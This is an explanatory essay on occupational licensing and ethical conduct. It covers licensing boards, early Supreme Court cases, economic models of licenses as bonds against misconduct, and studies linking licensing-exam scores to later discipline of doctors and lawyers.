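# Professional licensing and ethical conduct: what occupational oversight does and does not guarantee

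## What does a professional license certify?

Occupational licensing is regulation that forbids people to do certain kinds of work without a government's permission. In the United States, it covers physicians, lawyers, nurses, teachers and barbers. State governments issue most of the licenses, but Furth (2016) points out in *Understanding the Data on Occupational Licensing* that some cities license taxi drivers and the federal government licenses airplane pilots and merchant mariners. An applicant typically has to finish a course of study, pass an examination and pay a fee. Legislators defend these requirements as protection for a public that often cannot judge a practitioner's work until it has caused harm, while many economists reply that licensing also raises prices and keeps willing workers out. Most of that argument concerns skill rather than honesty. Whether a license gives the public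 any assurance that its holder will behave honestly depends first on what the government checks before and after granting it.

### Licenses, certifications and registrations

A license, in the strict sense, is government permission without which it is illegal to do a given kind of work. For example, a person who works as a cosmetologist without a license breaks the law, regardless of skill. A certification shows a qualification but does not bar others from doing the work. A project manager who passes a private body's examination can advertise the fact, but people who have not taken the examination may also manage projects for a living. Registration is also compulsory, but it requires much less than a license. The worker gives a name to the government and pays a fee, and needs no significant training or testing. *Foxes at the Henhouse* (Allensworth, 2017), a survey of state licensing law,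 gives the example of registration for California's process servers, who deliver court papers to the people named in them.

Some states also have title laws, under which anyone may do the work but only qualified people may call themselves, for example, accountants. Legislatures use "license" and "certificate" loosely, so a statute's wording doesn't reliably show which of these arrangements is in force. Allensworth, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, had to interpret each statute to find out whether a person without the credential could lawfully do the job.

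### How many workers hold a license

The latest official figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Certification and licensing status of the employed by occupation, 2025 annual averages*. In 2025, 21.6 percent of employed people in the United States, or about 35 million workers, held a license. Another 2.5 percent had a certification but no license. The averages exclude October, when a government shutdown stopped data collection. The share with a license varied widely by field. It was 71.3 percent among healthcare practitioners and technicians, 59.8 percent in legal occupations, and 19.1 percent in architecture and engineering. In computer and mathematical occupations it was 6.4 percent, slightly below the share of workers there who had only a certification.

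Other estimates run from about a fifth of the workforce to nearly a third. Kleiner and Krueger (2009), in *Analyzing the Extent and Influence of Occupational Licensing on the Labor Market*, used a purpose-built survey and found 29 percent, or 35 percent with government certifications added. In a later study for the Institute for Justice, a law firm that campaigns against licensing rules, Kleiner and Vorotnikov found 19 percent. Part of the gap may come from who answered and how. Kleiner and Vorotnikov had earlier obtained 22 percent from an online Harris poll alone. The 19 percent figure came from combined data, half from that poll and half from home visits and telephone calls. The poll had more graduates, older people, white people and public employees than the combined data, and all of these groups are more likely to hold licenses.

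Definitions account for more of the spread. The official survey asks people whether they have an active certification or license, and then whether any government issued it. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Frequently asked questions about data on certifications and licenses*, anyone who answers yes to the second question is classed as licensed. A computer technician with a real estate license therefore counts, although the job does not require it. Allensworth uses a stricter test, counting only state permission that follows a significant investment in education or an examination, and still arrives at about one worker in five.

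People also answer inaccurately. Furth, then at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, examined the 2015 responses and found that 18 percent of physicians and surgeons appeared to have no government-issued credential, which is very unlikely to be true. One member of a household often answers for the rest, and people who answered for themselves were 8 percent more likely to report a license. Some people may also not think of their credential as a license. According to one list, eight states licensed travel agents, but only a quarter of the agents surveyed in those states (a tiny sample of 34) reported a license. They only had to register and pay a fee, which many may not have considered a license. The official figure therefore probably undercounts people with some government credential. It could be too high or too low as a count of people whose current job legally requires one.

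The trend is less disputed. *Analyzing Occupational Licensing Across Nations* (Hartley and Kleiner, 2026) puts the licensed share of American workers at about 5 percent in the 1950s and roughly 25 percent by the early 2000s.

### The licensing board

A state legislature decides which occupations need a license and then usually leaves a licensing board to run the system. The board admits people to the occupation, sets the rules of practice, and disciplines members who break them. *Licensing Health Care Professionals* (2003), an article in the *Journal of Medical Regulation*, describes the health boards' work similarly: minimum standards of education, limits on what each profession may do, and action against the worst practitioners. Setting the rules of practice is the task least familiar to outsiders, and it can matter a good deal. For instance, the Texas medical board had a rule that a doctor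 could not establish a relationship with a patient without meeting in person, which kept a telemedicine company from treating new patients by telephone or video.

Allensworth counted 1,790 boards of this kind, an average of 39 per state, with Alabama and Texas tied for the most at 49 each. The count covers boards that state statutes created to regulate licensed occupations, so it leaves out state bar associations. About 78 percent of the boards have express statutory authority to make rules.

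Governors usually appoint the members, according to *Choosing the Gatekeepers* by the Pacific Legal Foundation, another legal group opposed to licensing restrictions. But statutes narrow the governor's choice by specifying which occupations must fill which seats. Allensworth found that 1,515 of the 1,790 boards, or 85 percent, must by law have a majority of currently licensed practitioners from the occupations they regulate. Some of these boards reach a majority only by combining different types of licensee, such as a veterinary board with four veterinarians, one veterinary technician and three members of the public. A single type of licensee has a majority on 1,239 boards, or 69 percent of the total.

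In practice, licensees have more control over boards than the statutes require. Allensworth read the minutes of more than eighty boards and found that vacant seats were disproportionately those of public members. Maine's board for radiologic technology should have had four licensees among nine members, but with five seats vacant, three of its four members were licensees. Some public members cannot vote on the questions that matter most to the occupation. In South Carolina, the lay member of the dental board had no vote on licensing examinations. The Texas engineering board had no statutory majority of engineers, but its licensing committee was all engineers. These examples come from about 5 percent of boards, and Allensworth did not present them as a measure of how common the practice is. But each gave licensees more control, which suggests that 85 percent is a conservative figure.

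This arrangement is usually called self-regulation. Vanderbilt Law School's *Why Professional Licensing Doesn’t Work*, a summary of Allensworth's later book, describes a "grand bargain" in which professions avoid government interference in return for regulating themselves in the interest of public safety. A serious argument for self-regulation is that other doctors are better placed than a governor's office to judge whether a surgeon operated badly. That argument is strongest where skill is in question, and weaker for misconduct such as forging a bill, which can be recognized without medical training.

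### Competence and ethical conduct

A person can have competence without ethical conduct, or the reverse. Competence is the knowledge and skill to do the work to an accepted standard. Ethical conduct is using that skill honestly and in the interest of clients and the public, including when this goes against the practitioner's own interests.

A surgeon can be honest and careful with patients but still be bad at surgery. Such a surgeon may never have learned to control bleeding properly and may not realize how much worse their results are than their colleagues'. This is a failure of competence that better training might fix and a good examination might have caught.

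More training in surgery or pharmacology would not stop a skilled surgeon from selling opioid prescriptions to people with no medical need for them, because the surgeon already knows what the drugs do. In *Rebecca Haw Allensworth on How Professional Licenses are Rigging the Game*, Allensworth described a roughly similar real case to the political scientist Yascha Mounk. A licensed doctor, already on probation and without authority to prescribe opioids, obtained prescription forms that a friend had signed in advance. The doctor then sold prescriptions for sedatives and an opioid addiction medication out of a car for about $300 each.

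A third case involves little or no greed. An engineer calculates that a support in a new structure will probably fail under load. The employer is late on the contract and makes it clear that an engineer who delays the work will soon be fired, so the engineer signs off. The engineer's competence is part of what makes this wrong, since a less competent engineer might have missed the flaw and signed in good faith. The case also shows why the definition of ethical conduct has to mention what a practitioner stands to lose. Most practitioners behave well when they risk nothing by it, but the public needs to know how they behave when their salary is at stake.

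Incompetence and misconduct are not always easy to tell apart. Suppose a family doctor attends a weekend course and starts offering cosmetic surgery. If a patient comes to harm, the immediate cause is lack of skill. But the doctor may be competent at family medicine, and chose to take on the surgery with a fee in mind, probably without telling the patient how little training they had. Whether this is incompetence or misconduct depends largely on what the doctor knew. If they sincerely overestimated the course, the fault is arguably one of competence, but if they knew better, they deceived the patient. The same difficulty arises with a practitioner who stops keeping up with the field. Anyone who reads only that a board disciplined such a person cannot tell whether the cause was incompetence or misconduct, and often it will have been both.

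### Two Supreme Court cases

American lawmakers and judges have claimed both aims for licensing since the nineteenth century. In *Dent v. West Virginia* (1889), the U.S. Supreme Court considered an 1882 statute that gave people three ways to qualify as physicians: a diploma from a reputable medical college, ten years of continuous practice in the state before March 1881, or an examination before members of the state board of health. Dent had practiced in Newburg since 1876, too recently to qualify by experience. His diploma was from a Cincinnati college that the board did not consider reputable, and he did not take the examination. He kept treating patients, and a West Virginia court fined him $50.

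Dent argued that the state had taken away his profession without due process of law. Justice Field, writing for the Court, rejected the argument. A state could protect its people against "ignorance and incapacity" and also against "deception and fraud", provided that the conditions it set had some relation to the occupation and that applicants could meet them by reasonable study. Field's reason for allowing such conditions in medicine was that almost everyone may need a doctor and few can judge a doctor's learning, so that patients have to rely on the license. He added that the state might impose new conditions on existing practitioners as medical knowledge advanced. It is a broad statement of purpose attached to a narrow statute. All three of West Virginia's routes were evidence of training or experience. The law dealt with honesty mainly by punishing applicants who passed off someone else's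 diploma as their own or lied under oath. (The document it required was called a certificate, but since practice without one was a crime, it was a license in the sense used here.)

Nine years later, the U.S. Supreme Court directly considered character in *Hawker v. New York* (1898). In 1878, a New York court had convicted Hawker, a doctor, of performing an abortion and sentenced him to ten years in prison. In the 1890s, the state made it a crime for anyone with a felony conviction to practice medicine. After Hawker saw a patient in February 1896, the state prosecuted him under the new law, and he was fined $250. He objected that New York was punishing him a second time for the old offense.

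The majority disagreed. Justice Brewer wrote that "character is as important a qualification as knowledge." He reasoned that a state that may examine a doctor's learning may also decide what counts as evidence of good character, and may even treat a conviction as conclusive evidence of bad character. Brewer conceded that an offender might reform and that the rule would sometimes be harsh, but held that a legislature may make a general rule from what is ordinarily true. A state could not, however, adopt a test with no relation to character. Justice Harlan and two colleagues dissented. Harlan pointed out that the New York law took no account of a doctor's character at the time the law passed. It covered every felony, connected with medicine or not, and would have barred a doctor who had lived blamelessly for fifty years since the crime.

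Harlan objected partly to the punishment and partly to the lack of evidence, and the second objection remained unresolved after the case. The majority relied on common experience to link a past crime to present unfitness, without asking whether doctors with convictions treated their patients worse. *Hawker* therefore settled that a state may screen for character, but the Court left the empirical question of how well any particular screen works to legislatures.

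### How a board can influence conduct

A board has four ways to do so. The first is screening at entry, usually through a good moral character requirement, under which applicants must show that they have been honest and obeyed the law. Boards commonly ask about criminal convictions, and some also ask for references. The second is an ethics test on the profession's rules of conduct, which applicants take alongside the technical exam or as part of it.

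The third is a code of conduct, which sets out what the profession forbids and gives a board definite rules to enforce. One old example is a Washington statute of 1890, which New York's lawyers collected for *Hawker* and the Court reprinted in a footnote. It defined "unprofessional or dishonorable conduct" by physicians to include acts that had little to do with medical skill, such as taking a fee on the promise of curing a plainly incurable disease, betraying a patient's secrets, hiring touts to bring in business and publishing false advertisements.

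The fourth is discipline, a board's formal response to misconduct after a complaint or a conviction. The mildest penalty is a reprimand, and the most severe is revoking the license. A board can also suspend the license temporarily or put the practitioner on probation, with conditions such as supervision or addiction treatment. An employer can dismiss a doctor or an engineer, and a private association can expel one, but neither can make it illegal for that person to practice elsewhere in the state.

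## How could a license make anyone behave ethically?

The economic case for licensing begins with how little clients know. Arrow (1963), in *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care*, pointed out that patients cannot test a treatment before they undergo it. Buyers of most goods learn from experience, but few people have the same serious illness often enough to find out which doctors treat it well. Recovery is also unpredictable, so a good result doesn't prove the doctor was good. The doctor knows far more than the patient about what a treatment is likely to do, and both know this. Economists call this an information asymmetry, and Arrow thought it existed in all professions to some degree.

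Clients don't know who is skilled, and they can't see whether a skilled person is serving them honestly. Svorny (1997), in *Licensing, Market Entry Regulation*, a survey of the economic literature, describes these as the problems of finding qualified people and motivating them. An entry exam helps only with the first, and Svorny concludes that it cannot screen out people who might defraud patients. Even the assurance of skill is limited. The economist Reuben Kessel remarked to Arrow that entry rules guarantee only that doctors were trained, not that they will keep performing well as medicine changes.

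### Minimum standards

When customers can't judge quality, good practitioners can be driven out of the market. George Akerlof described this process in his 1970 article *The Market for "Lemons"* (slang for bad used cars). Suppose half the surgeons in a city do work worth $1,000 to a patient, and the other half do work worth $400. Patients who can't tell them apart will pay about $700. If the good surgeons can earn $800 for the same hours in another job, they leave, and once patients realize this, they will pay no more than $400. Patients would have paid a good surgeon $900, and the surgeon would have accepted, but they can't make that deal because patients can't tell which surgeons are good.

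In 1979, Hayne Leland showed that a minimum standard can sometimes repair such a market. If the state bars the $400 surgeons, patients can safely pay more than $800, and the good surgeons return. The standard raises quality partly by raising pay. But Leland found this benefit only in some markets. Svorny notes that Leland meant his result as a counterexample to the view that minimum standards can never help, and that he preferred certification, which leaves people free to buy a cheaper service.

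Other models are less favorable to licensing. Simmons (2018), writing for Stanford's business school, describes a theoretical model by the economist Jonathan Berk in which removing the least skilled practitioners raises prices for two reasons. Clients pay more because they are less likely to get a charlatan, which is a fair exchange. They also pay more because fewer practitioners are competing for their business, and this second increase leaves them worse off than before.

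Leland also concluded that a profession that sets its own standard will probably set it too high. The higher price benefits practitioners but hurts clients, and the standard shuts some people out of the work. Legislatures also commonly exempt existing practitioners when tightening entry requirements. Leland's concern applies widely in the United States, where practitioners control most licensing boards.

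Leland's argument, however, is about ability. The surgeons in the example above are either good or bad, and none chooses to do worse work than they could.

### Required training

Shapiro (1986), in *Investment, Moral Hazard, and Occupational Licensing*, added that choice. In his model, training makes good work easier, so trained people are less tempted to cut corners. For example, a proper diagnosis might take a poorly trained doctor three hours and a well-trained doctor one hour, while either can guess in ten minutes. The fee is the same, and the patient can't immediately tell a diagnosis from a guess. Guessing saves the poorly trained doctor almost three hours, but the well-trained doctor only fifty minutes. Reputation still has to matter somewhat, because a doctor who lost nothing by guessing would have no reason to spend even the extra fifty minutes.

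Required training helps clients who value quality highly, at the expense of those who don't. Someone with a complicated estate may be glad that every lawyer has years of schooling, but someone who wants a one-page will has to pay for the same schooling. Shapiro found that licensing may increase the combined benefit to buyers and sellers when clients can't observe how much training a practitioner has. When they can observe it, licensing makes some people worse off and nobody better off, because clients who want a highly trained practitioner could choose one anyway.

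Svorny reads Shapiro's model as supporting certification as much as licensing. But in the model, certification may also lead practitioners to train far more than the work requires in order to impress clients, and everyone may end up worse off than under licensing or no regulation.

This mechanism is more convincing as a way to reduce carelessness than as a way to reduce fraud. Medical school helps a doctor reach an honest diagnosis faster, but it doesn't make a false bill less profitable.

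### The license as a bond

To deter fraud, a license has to give its holder something to lose. The idea dates back at least to 1776, when Adam Smith wrote that goldsmiths earned more than equally skilled workmen because customers trusted them with precious metals. *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and the Compensation of Enforcers* (Becker and Stigler, 1974) applies it to public officials who might take bribes. The government sets an official's pay over two periods, taking into account the size of the bribe and the chance of catching anyone who accepts it. High pay makes an honest career worth protecting, and the government can recover the expense by charging an entrance fee. The fee works like a bond, a deposit that a person forfeits by breaking the rules. Becker and Stigler combined high pay with monitoring because pay alone was not enough.

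Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, applied similar reasoning to businesses. They assumed that managers place no value on honesty for its own sake, that no court enforces contracts, and that every buyer learns immediately when a firm cheats. Even then, a firm cheats if its price only just covers its costs, because it loses no profit when customers leave. It stays honest only if the extra profit it expects from future sales is worth more today than the one-time gain from cheating. Money the firm has spent and can't recover, including the cost of acquiring skills, also serves as collateral. In a footnote, they added that government regulation may need similar support, such as restrictions on entry or a forfeitable deposit.

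Svorny argued that medical licensing discourages misconduct by giving doctors more to lose. Barriers to entry raise doctors' incomes, and a doctor who loses the license loses both the higher income and the return on years of training. Certification can't create the same incentive, because uncertified competitors would push the extra income down. Fines can fail because an offender can move assets out of reach or go bankrupt. Taxi permits can create an incentive similar to that of medical licenses. Some cities limit the number of permits, which can make each one very valuable. A driver who might lose one has a strong reason not to refuse unprofitable trips, even if the permit doesn't certify the driver's skill.

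For a practitioner who cares only about money, misconduct is a bad bet if

p × L > G

where p is the chance that a board catches the practitioner and takes away the license, L is the income the practitioner would then lose, and G is the gain from the misconduct.

Suppose a license raises a practitioner's income by $10,000 a year and the practitioner has 20 years left to work. Discounted at 5 percent a year, that extra income is worth about $125,000 today. If misconduct carries a 2 percent chance of losing the license, the threat of losing it deters only misconduct that would bring in less than about $2,500. If the chance is 20 percent, the limit rises to about $25,000.

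A premium of $10,000 is high for most occupations. The economist Edward Timmons, writing for Econlib, puts the average at 4 to 6 percent of earnings, so a typical worker would need to earn roughly $200,000 to receive that much. But people with long training can lose much more than the premium if they lose their license. A surgeon who would earn $100,000 a year less in any other job would lose about $1.25 million over 20 years, and a 2 percent risk of that loss would outweigh a gain of up to $25,000.

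The threat of losing a license can deter misconduct even when the training was a poor investment. Kleiner and Soltas (2022) estimated that higher wages repay workers for only 60 percent of the cost of the training that licensing laws require. That may discourage people from entering a licensed occupation, but those who have already trained can't recover the cost, and they would still lose the higher wages if a board revoked their license.

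L also depends on the penalty and on how much of the practitioner's career remains. The table uses the same $10,000 premium and 5 percent discount rate, with an assumed probation cost to the practitioner of $2,000 a year in supervision and lost work.

| Penalty | Income lost (L) | Largest gain deterred at p = 2% | Largest gain deterred at p = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revocation, 20 years left | $125,000 | $2,500 | $25,000 |
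| Revocation, 5 years left | $43,000 | $870 | $8,700 |
| Suspension for one year | $9,500 | $190 | $1,900 |
| Probation for three years | $5,400 | $110 | $1,100 |

In this example, a board that uses probation instead of revocation removes more than 95 percent of the deterrent, even if it catches as many people. Probation may still be the better choice for other reasons, especially if the practitioner can recover from an addiction. But clients keep paying the higher prices that support the bond even if the board never collects it.

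The chance of losing a license is low partly because several things have to happen first. Suppose clients notice half of all misconduct and report 40 percent of what they notice. If the board acts on half of those reports and revokes the license in a fifth of the cases it acts on, 2 percent of misconduct leads to revocation. Clients' ignorance, the reason for licensing, also makes misconduct harder for them to notice and report. The threat of losing a license therefore tends to be weakest where clients most need it, unless someone better informed than the client is also watching.

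In principle, a large enough loss could make up for weak detection. Dickens, Katz and Lang (2021) describe this as a puzzle about employers: monitoring workers costs money and demanding a larger bond costs nothing, so firms should rely on large bonds. With p at 2 percent, deterring a $25,000 fraud would take a license premium of about $100,000 a year. But governments cannot punish as harshly as they like. *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* cites fairness and constitutional limits, under which a punishment should fit the crime. A board may understandably hesitate to end a career over $3,000 in false bills, and a more valuable license makes revocation harsher. If the board then settles for probation, a higher premium may add very little deterrence.

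A state can usually deter misconduct more cheaply by raising the chance that offenders lose their licenses than by raising the premium that licensed practitioners earn. Suppose an occupation has 1,000 practitioners, each with a $10,000 annual premium and a 2 percent chance of losing the license for misconduct. The state could double the deterrent by restricting entry until the premium reached $20,000, which would cost clients roughly another $10 million a year. Doubling the chance of detection and removal to 4 percent would have the same effect, and $10 million a year would pay for 100 investigators at $100,000 each. Svorny likewise treats licensing and discipline as substitutes, and notes that researchers have paid little attention to how governments divide money between them. Restricted entry can deter misconduct only if practitioners believe that the board will catch and remove offenders.

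Other penalties can help. *Quality-Ensuring Profits*, which extends Klein and Leffler's work, includes a case in which the legal penalty for fraud is too low to deter it alone. A firm may still stay honest if honest sales are profitable enough, because it then has less reason to risk the penalty. Employers can also help monitor professionals. Svorny observed in 1997 that American courts had made hospitals more liable for their doctors' misconduct, and that hospitals were therefore reviewing doctors' work more seriously. She suggested that continued licensing might be desirable only for doctors whom no institution or colleague oversees, such as those in solo practice.

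The bond is weakest for people near the end of their careers. Klein and Leffler showed that no premium can keep a firm honest in a final period that everyone knows about, since it has no future sales to lose. Similarly, an engineer who retires next month has little future income from the license to lose. A pension that employees forfeit for dishonesty can still give them a reason to behave well, and *Pension Forfeiture and Police Misconduct* (Johnsen and Marcus, 2020) applies this idea to police officers. But someone has to enforce the forfeiture. New Jersey law requires honorable service for a public pension, yet the Office of the State Comptroller opened an investigation because of concerns that officers guilty of significant misconduct were retiring with full or only slightly reduced pensions (*Hidden in Plain Sight*, 2026).

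A professional can also gain from misconduct by avoiding a loss. An engineer who would be fired for refusing to approve an unsafe design, and would need six months to find another job, might save $50,000 by signing. In the example above, the threat of revocation deters misconduct only when the gain is below $25,000, even if p is 20 percent.

Another problem is that the bond argument can justify almost anything that raises a profession's income. Svorny accepts this implication. On her reasoning, advertising bans are desirable if they protect doctors' extra profits, and even the price-fixing that Kessel condemned may have been socially useful. This reasoning holds if boards reliably take the extra income away from practitioners who cheat. If they don't, the restrictions enrich dishonest practitioners as well as honest ones.

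### Professional norms

The managers in Klein and Leffler's model are honest only when honesty is profitable, but many real practitioners would refuse to cheat a client even if they were certain they wouldn't be caught. Sociologists attribute this partly to training and to contact with other professionals. Arrow borrowed the term "collectivity-orientation" from the sociologist Talcott Parsons for the expectation that doctors, unlike salespeople, will put the patient's welfare ahead of their own interests. Patients can't check most of what a doctor does, so they rely on this sense of obligation, and Arrow considered it part of what they pay for. In his account, doctors avoided advertising and open price competition because looking eager for profit would undermine trust. He acknowledged that the ethical pressure was weaker in practice than in theory, but doubted that it had no effect.

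The bond calculation can also include norms. If a doctor would feel bad enough about a fraud to turn down $20,000 for it, a 2 percent risk of losing the $125,000 license premium raises that amount only to $22,500. Conscience deters this doctor much more than the risk of losing the premium does. But it isn't clear how much of that conscience is due to the license. Medical schools and colleagues could teach the same values under a system of certification, and some people probably choose medicine because they already hold them. Licensing may help by making everyone go through the training, but an applicant can sit through years of it without absorbing its values.

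Over the next decade, critics attacked Arrow's view and rejected the idea that patients have to depend on doctors' benevolence. The economist James C. Robinson, in a passage republished by the Cato Institute, calls it ironic that Arrow described the trusted doctor this way just before a "massive and largely successful assault" on that picture.

The most damaging criticism is that professional loyalty can protect colleagues instead of clients. Econlib's *Occupational Licensing* argues that professionals are reluctant to report one another and often regard public criticism of a colleague as disloyal, however serious the offense. It adds that licensing boards usually pursue unlicensed competitors more zealously than their own members. If so, the peers who teach a young doctor to be honest may also teach them to keep quiet about a dishonest partner. Colleagues are often the only people who know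 enough to recognize misconduct, so their silence also weakens the bond. If that silence cut the chance of losing a license from 20 percent to 10 percent, the largest gain from misconduct that the bond could deter in the example would fall from $25,000 to $12,500.

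## Do people who pass harder competence exams behave better?

An exam in pharmacology or contract law might help predict who will forge a bill, even though it doesn't test for that. Passing takes months of steady work, and people who prepare conscientiously may also keep honest records and return clients' calls. If so, a hard exam would unintentionally screen for character, and Svorny's conclusion that entry exams can't keep out fraudsters would be too pessimistic. Researchers have looked for this link by matching exam results with later disciplinary records, mostly for doctors and lawyers.

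### Doctors

American doctors with an MD take a national licensing exam, the USMLE, in parts called Steps, and Step 3 is the last before they may practice without supervision. *An Examination of the Associations Among USMLE Step 3 Scores and Likelihood...* (2022) covered 275,392 board-certified physicians who passed Step 3 between 2000 and 2017. For each additional standard deviation in a physician's score (roughly the gap between the average candidate and one who outscores 84 percent of the others), the odds of discipline by a state medical board were 23 percent lower. The analysis adjusted for specialty, state and scores on earlier Steps, so the result isn't just due to weaker candidates entering specialties that attract more complaints.

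The difference is small in absolute terms because boards ever discipline only a small share of doctors. If boards disciplined 10 in 1,000 doctors with average scores, they would discipline about 7.7 in 1,000 of those who scored one standard deviation higher and about 13 in 1,000 of those who scored one standard deviation lower. A state that admitted 1,000 average scorers instead of 1,000 of these lower scorers would avoid about three disciplinary cases, but it would reject about 987 people who would never have been disciplined.

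*Association between American Board of Emergency Medicine certification performance...* (Reisdorff, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) followed 35,321 physicians who tried to earn certification in emergency medicine between 1979 and 2016. Candidates must pass a qualifying exam and then an oral exam. A severe action meant a state denied, suspended or revoked a license, or the physician surrendered it.

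| Exam record | Physicians | Physicians with a severe action | Rate per 1,000 physicians per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed both exams at the first attempt | 30,058 | 274 | 0.52 |
| Passed both after several attempts | 4,694 | 96 | 1.02 |
| Never passed | 569 | 23 | 1.88 |

Physicians who never passed received severe disciplinary actions at more than three times the rate of those who passed on the first attempt. But 70 percent of the physicians who received severe actions had passed both exams on the first attempt, because most physicians do. A board that relied on exam records to find future offenders would miss most of them.

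The widest gap in sanctions between low and high scorers comes from Britain. In *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance...* (2018), Wakeford, Ludka and colleagues matched marks on five postgraduate exams in general practice and internal medicine with sanctions by the General Medical Council, which licenses British doctors. Each exam had between 17,365 and 37,358 candidates, of whom 1 to 1.5 percent had received a sanction, ranging from a warning to removal from the register. The odds of a sanction were about 12 times as high for doctors at the 2.5th percentile of marks as for those at the 97.5th.

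That comparison does not adjust for other differences between the doctors. For example, graduates of foreign medical schools have lower average marks and receive more sanctions. When Wakeford and colleagues adjusted the internal medicine results for place of training, sex and experience, the association weakened but remained. The adjusted results imply a ratio of between 4 and 5 to 1 between the lowest and highest scorers, down from 10 or 11 to 1. The same calculation for Step 3 gives just under 3 to 1.

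In the British data, the risk of a sanction fell steadily across the whole range of marks. There was no threshold above which extra marks stopped mattering, as there would be if exams worked by catching a few dangerous doctors. Exams with real or simulated patients also predicted sanctions better than written tests. The stress of an investigation doesn't seem to explain the sanctioned doctors' low marks, since those who took the exam at least two years before a sanction had also done badly. Wakeford and colleagues suggest that the conscientiousness that makes doctors want to know more also makes them trustworthy. That is plausible, but the public register doesn't give detailed reasons for sanctions, so they couldn't check whether high scorers were more honest or just made fewer mistakes.

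### Negligence and dishonesty

None of these results separates incompetence from dishonesty. The emergency medicine study distinguishes severe penalties from mild ones, but a surgeon can lose a license for either botched operations or fraud. *Medical Board Discipline of Physicians for Spreading Medical Misinformation* counted 6,655 offenses in 3,128 disciplinary proceedings in the five most populous states. Negligence accounted for 28.7 percent of the offenses, poor record-keeping for 14.9 percent, inappropriate prescribing for 13.5 percent, criminal activity for 9.0 percent and inappropriate relations with patients for 3.0 percent.

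With that mix of offenses, high scorers could have much better records without being any more honest. Suppose doctors who score one standard deviation above average on Step 3 commit half as many negligence and record-keeping offenses as average doctors, and just as many of every other kind. Their total would be about 22 percent lower, almost the entire difference the Step 3 study found. Halving is a lot to expect from one standard deviation, so better conduct may account for some of the difference, but the total doesn't show how much.

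A dispute over the osteopathic licensing exam raises other problems. Osteopathic physicians, who hold a DO degree instead of an MD, usually take an exam called COMLEX-USA. In 2020, Roberts and colleagues reported that higher scores on two portions of it went with lower odds of discipline. The Sheriff of Sodium's *Journal Club*, a post on a medical education blog, points out that only 187 of the 26,196 physicians in the study had been in trouble with a board, and that four of the authors worked for the organization that runs the exam. They declared no conflict of interest. (The blogger isn't neutral either, and considers the exam superfluous.)

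Roberts and colleagues reported only results adjusted for sex and years in practice. Adjusting for sex is reasonable, since boards discipline men about twice as often as women. But readers also need the unadjusted figures to see how much the result depends on the adjustment, and adjustment made a large difference in the British data. The Sheriff of Sodium suspects that the association disappears without adjustment, but this is only a guess.

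Even the adjusted association is small in practice. Boards revoked 66 licenses, or about 0.25 percent of the total. On the post's assumptions, the risk of revocation was about 0.45 percent for physicians two standard deviations below average on one part of the clinical exam, and 0.14 percent for those two standard deviations above. The state would have to replace roughly 330 of the low scorers with high scorers to prevent one revocation. (The post says 385, which doesn't match its own risk estimates.)

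Three other COMLEX scores showed no clear association with discipline. One was the "humanistic" score on the clinical exam, which The Sheriff of Sodium would have expected to predict discipline best. This is some evidence against the idea that exams detect trustworthiness, but with only 187 cases the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

The samples also limit what these studies can show. Everyone in the Step 3 study had passed the exam and earned board certification, so the results don't show how people the exam kept out would have behaved. Reisdorff and colleagues come closer to showing this, because physicians can practice emergency medicine without the specialty's certification and the sample includes some who never earned it. But those physicians still needed a license, so to find out what a licensing exam does, researchers need to study people who entered the profession without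 taking one.

### Lawyers who skipped the bar exam

A rule called the diploma privilege lets graduates of certain law schools practice law without passing the bar exam. Disciplinary records are also a better guide to ethics in law than in medicine, because few legal cases concern competence. *Protecting the Guild or Protecting the Public?* (2022), an article in the *Georgetown Journal of Legal Ethics*, found competence violations in 12.9 percent of Wisconsin's disciplinary decisions, and most of those decisions also involved other violations. It cites a study by Levin and colleagues that found a share of 4 percent in Connecticut, where the most common violations involved communication, diligence, clients' property, fees and conflicts of interest.

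In the 1980s, four small states abolished diploma privilege, which had let graduates of their law schools practice without passing the bar exam. *Does the Bar Exam Protect the Public?* (Rozema, 2021) compared graduates of those schools before and after the change, using lawyers in nearby states to account for general trends. The exam requirement made little difference to public sanctions in the first ten years of their careers. After 25 years, 5.1 percent of the lawyers who hadn't needed to pass the exam had been publicly sanctioned, and Rozema estimated that the requirement lowered this to 3.9 percent.

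Even this modest effect may not be due to the bar exam. The same states changed other entry rules at about the same time, including adding a separate ethics exam and changing how they treated applicants with felony convictions, so Rozema could estimate only the combined effect of the changes. *Protecting the Guild or Protecting the Public?* also treats the delay as evidence against the exam, on the reasoning that any effect should be strongest soon after people take it. But if the exam works by keeping certain people out, they stay out for good, and a gap could take decades to show because states sanction so few young lawyers.

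Wisconsin kept the diploma privilege, which lets graduates of its two law schools practice there without taking the bar exam. *Protecting the Guild or Protecting the Public?* examined 666 public disciplinary decisions in the state from 2005 to 2019. Lawyers with the privilege made up 62.9 percent of the state's active lawyers and accounted for 62.0 percent of the cases, or 64.0 percent when cases involving lawyers now practicing in other states were excluded. Both differences from 62.9 percent are small enough to be explained by chance. If skipping the exam raised the risk of discipline as much as Rozema's figures suggest, these lawyers would have accounted for about 69 percent of cases.

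The two groups in Wisconsin may have differed from the start. Those who took the exam mostly came from law schools elsewhere, and they might have had worse records than the local graduates if they hadn't taken it. Random samples of fifty lawyers from each group looked similar in experience, sex and type of practice, but samples that small can't rule out other differences. Wisconsin also has a close-knit legal community that thinks highly of its law schools. The same policy might work less well in California, which has many more law schools of very uneven quality.

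### The California passing score

In 2017, California's law school deans asked for the state's bar exam passing score to be lowered from 1440 out of 2000, the second highest in the country, to between 1330 and 1390. The state's supreme court left it unchanged that year. Anderson and Muller (2019), in *The High Cost of Lowering the Bar*, argued that a lower score would probably lead to more misconduct. They collected public records on 240,707 California lawyers but had no individual exam scores, so they estimated each lawyer's score from the typical admissions test results at the lawyer's law school.

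Their model predicted that 8.8 percent of lawyers who scored exactly 1440 would face discipline over a 35-year career. The figure was 16.8 percent at 1350 and 19 percent at 1330. As a check, they compared lawyers who joined the bar in December, nearly all of whom had passed at the first attempt, with those who joined in June, more than half of whom had failed before. After 35 years, 4.7 percent of the December group and 9.1 percent of the June group had been disciplined.

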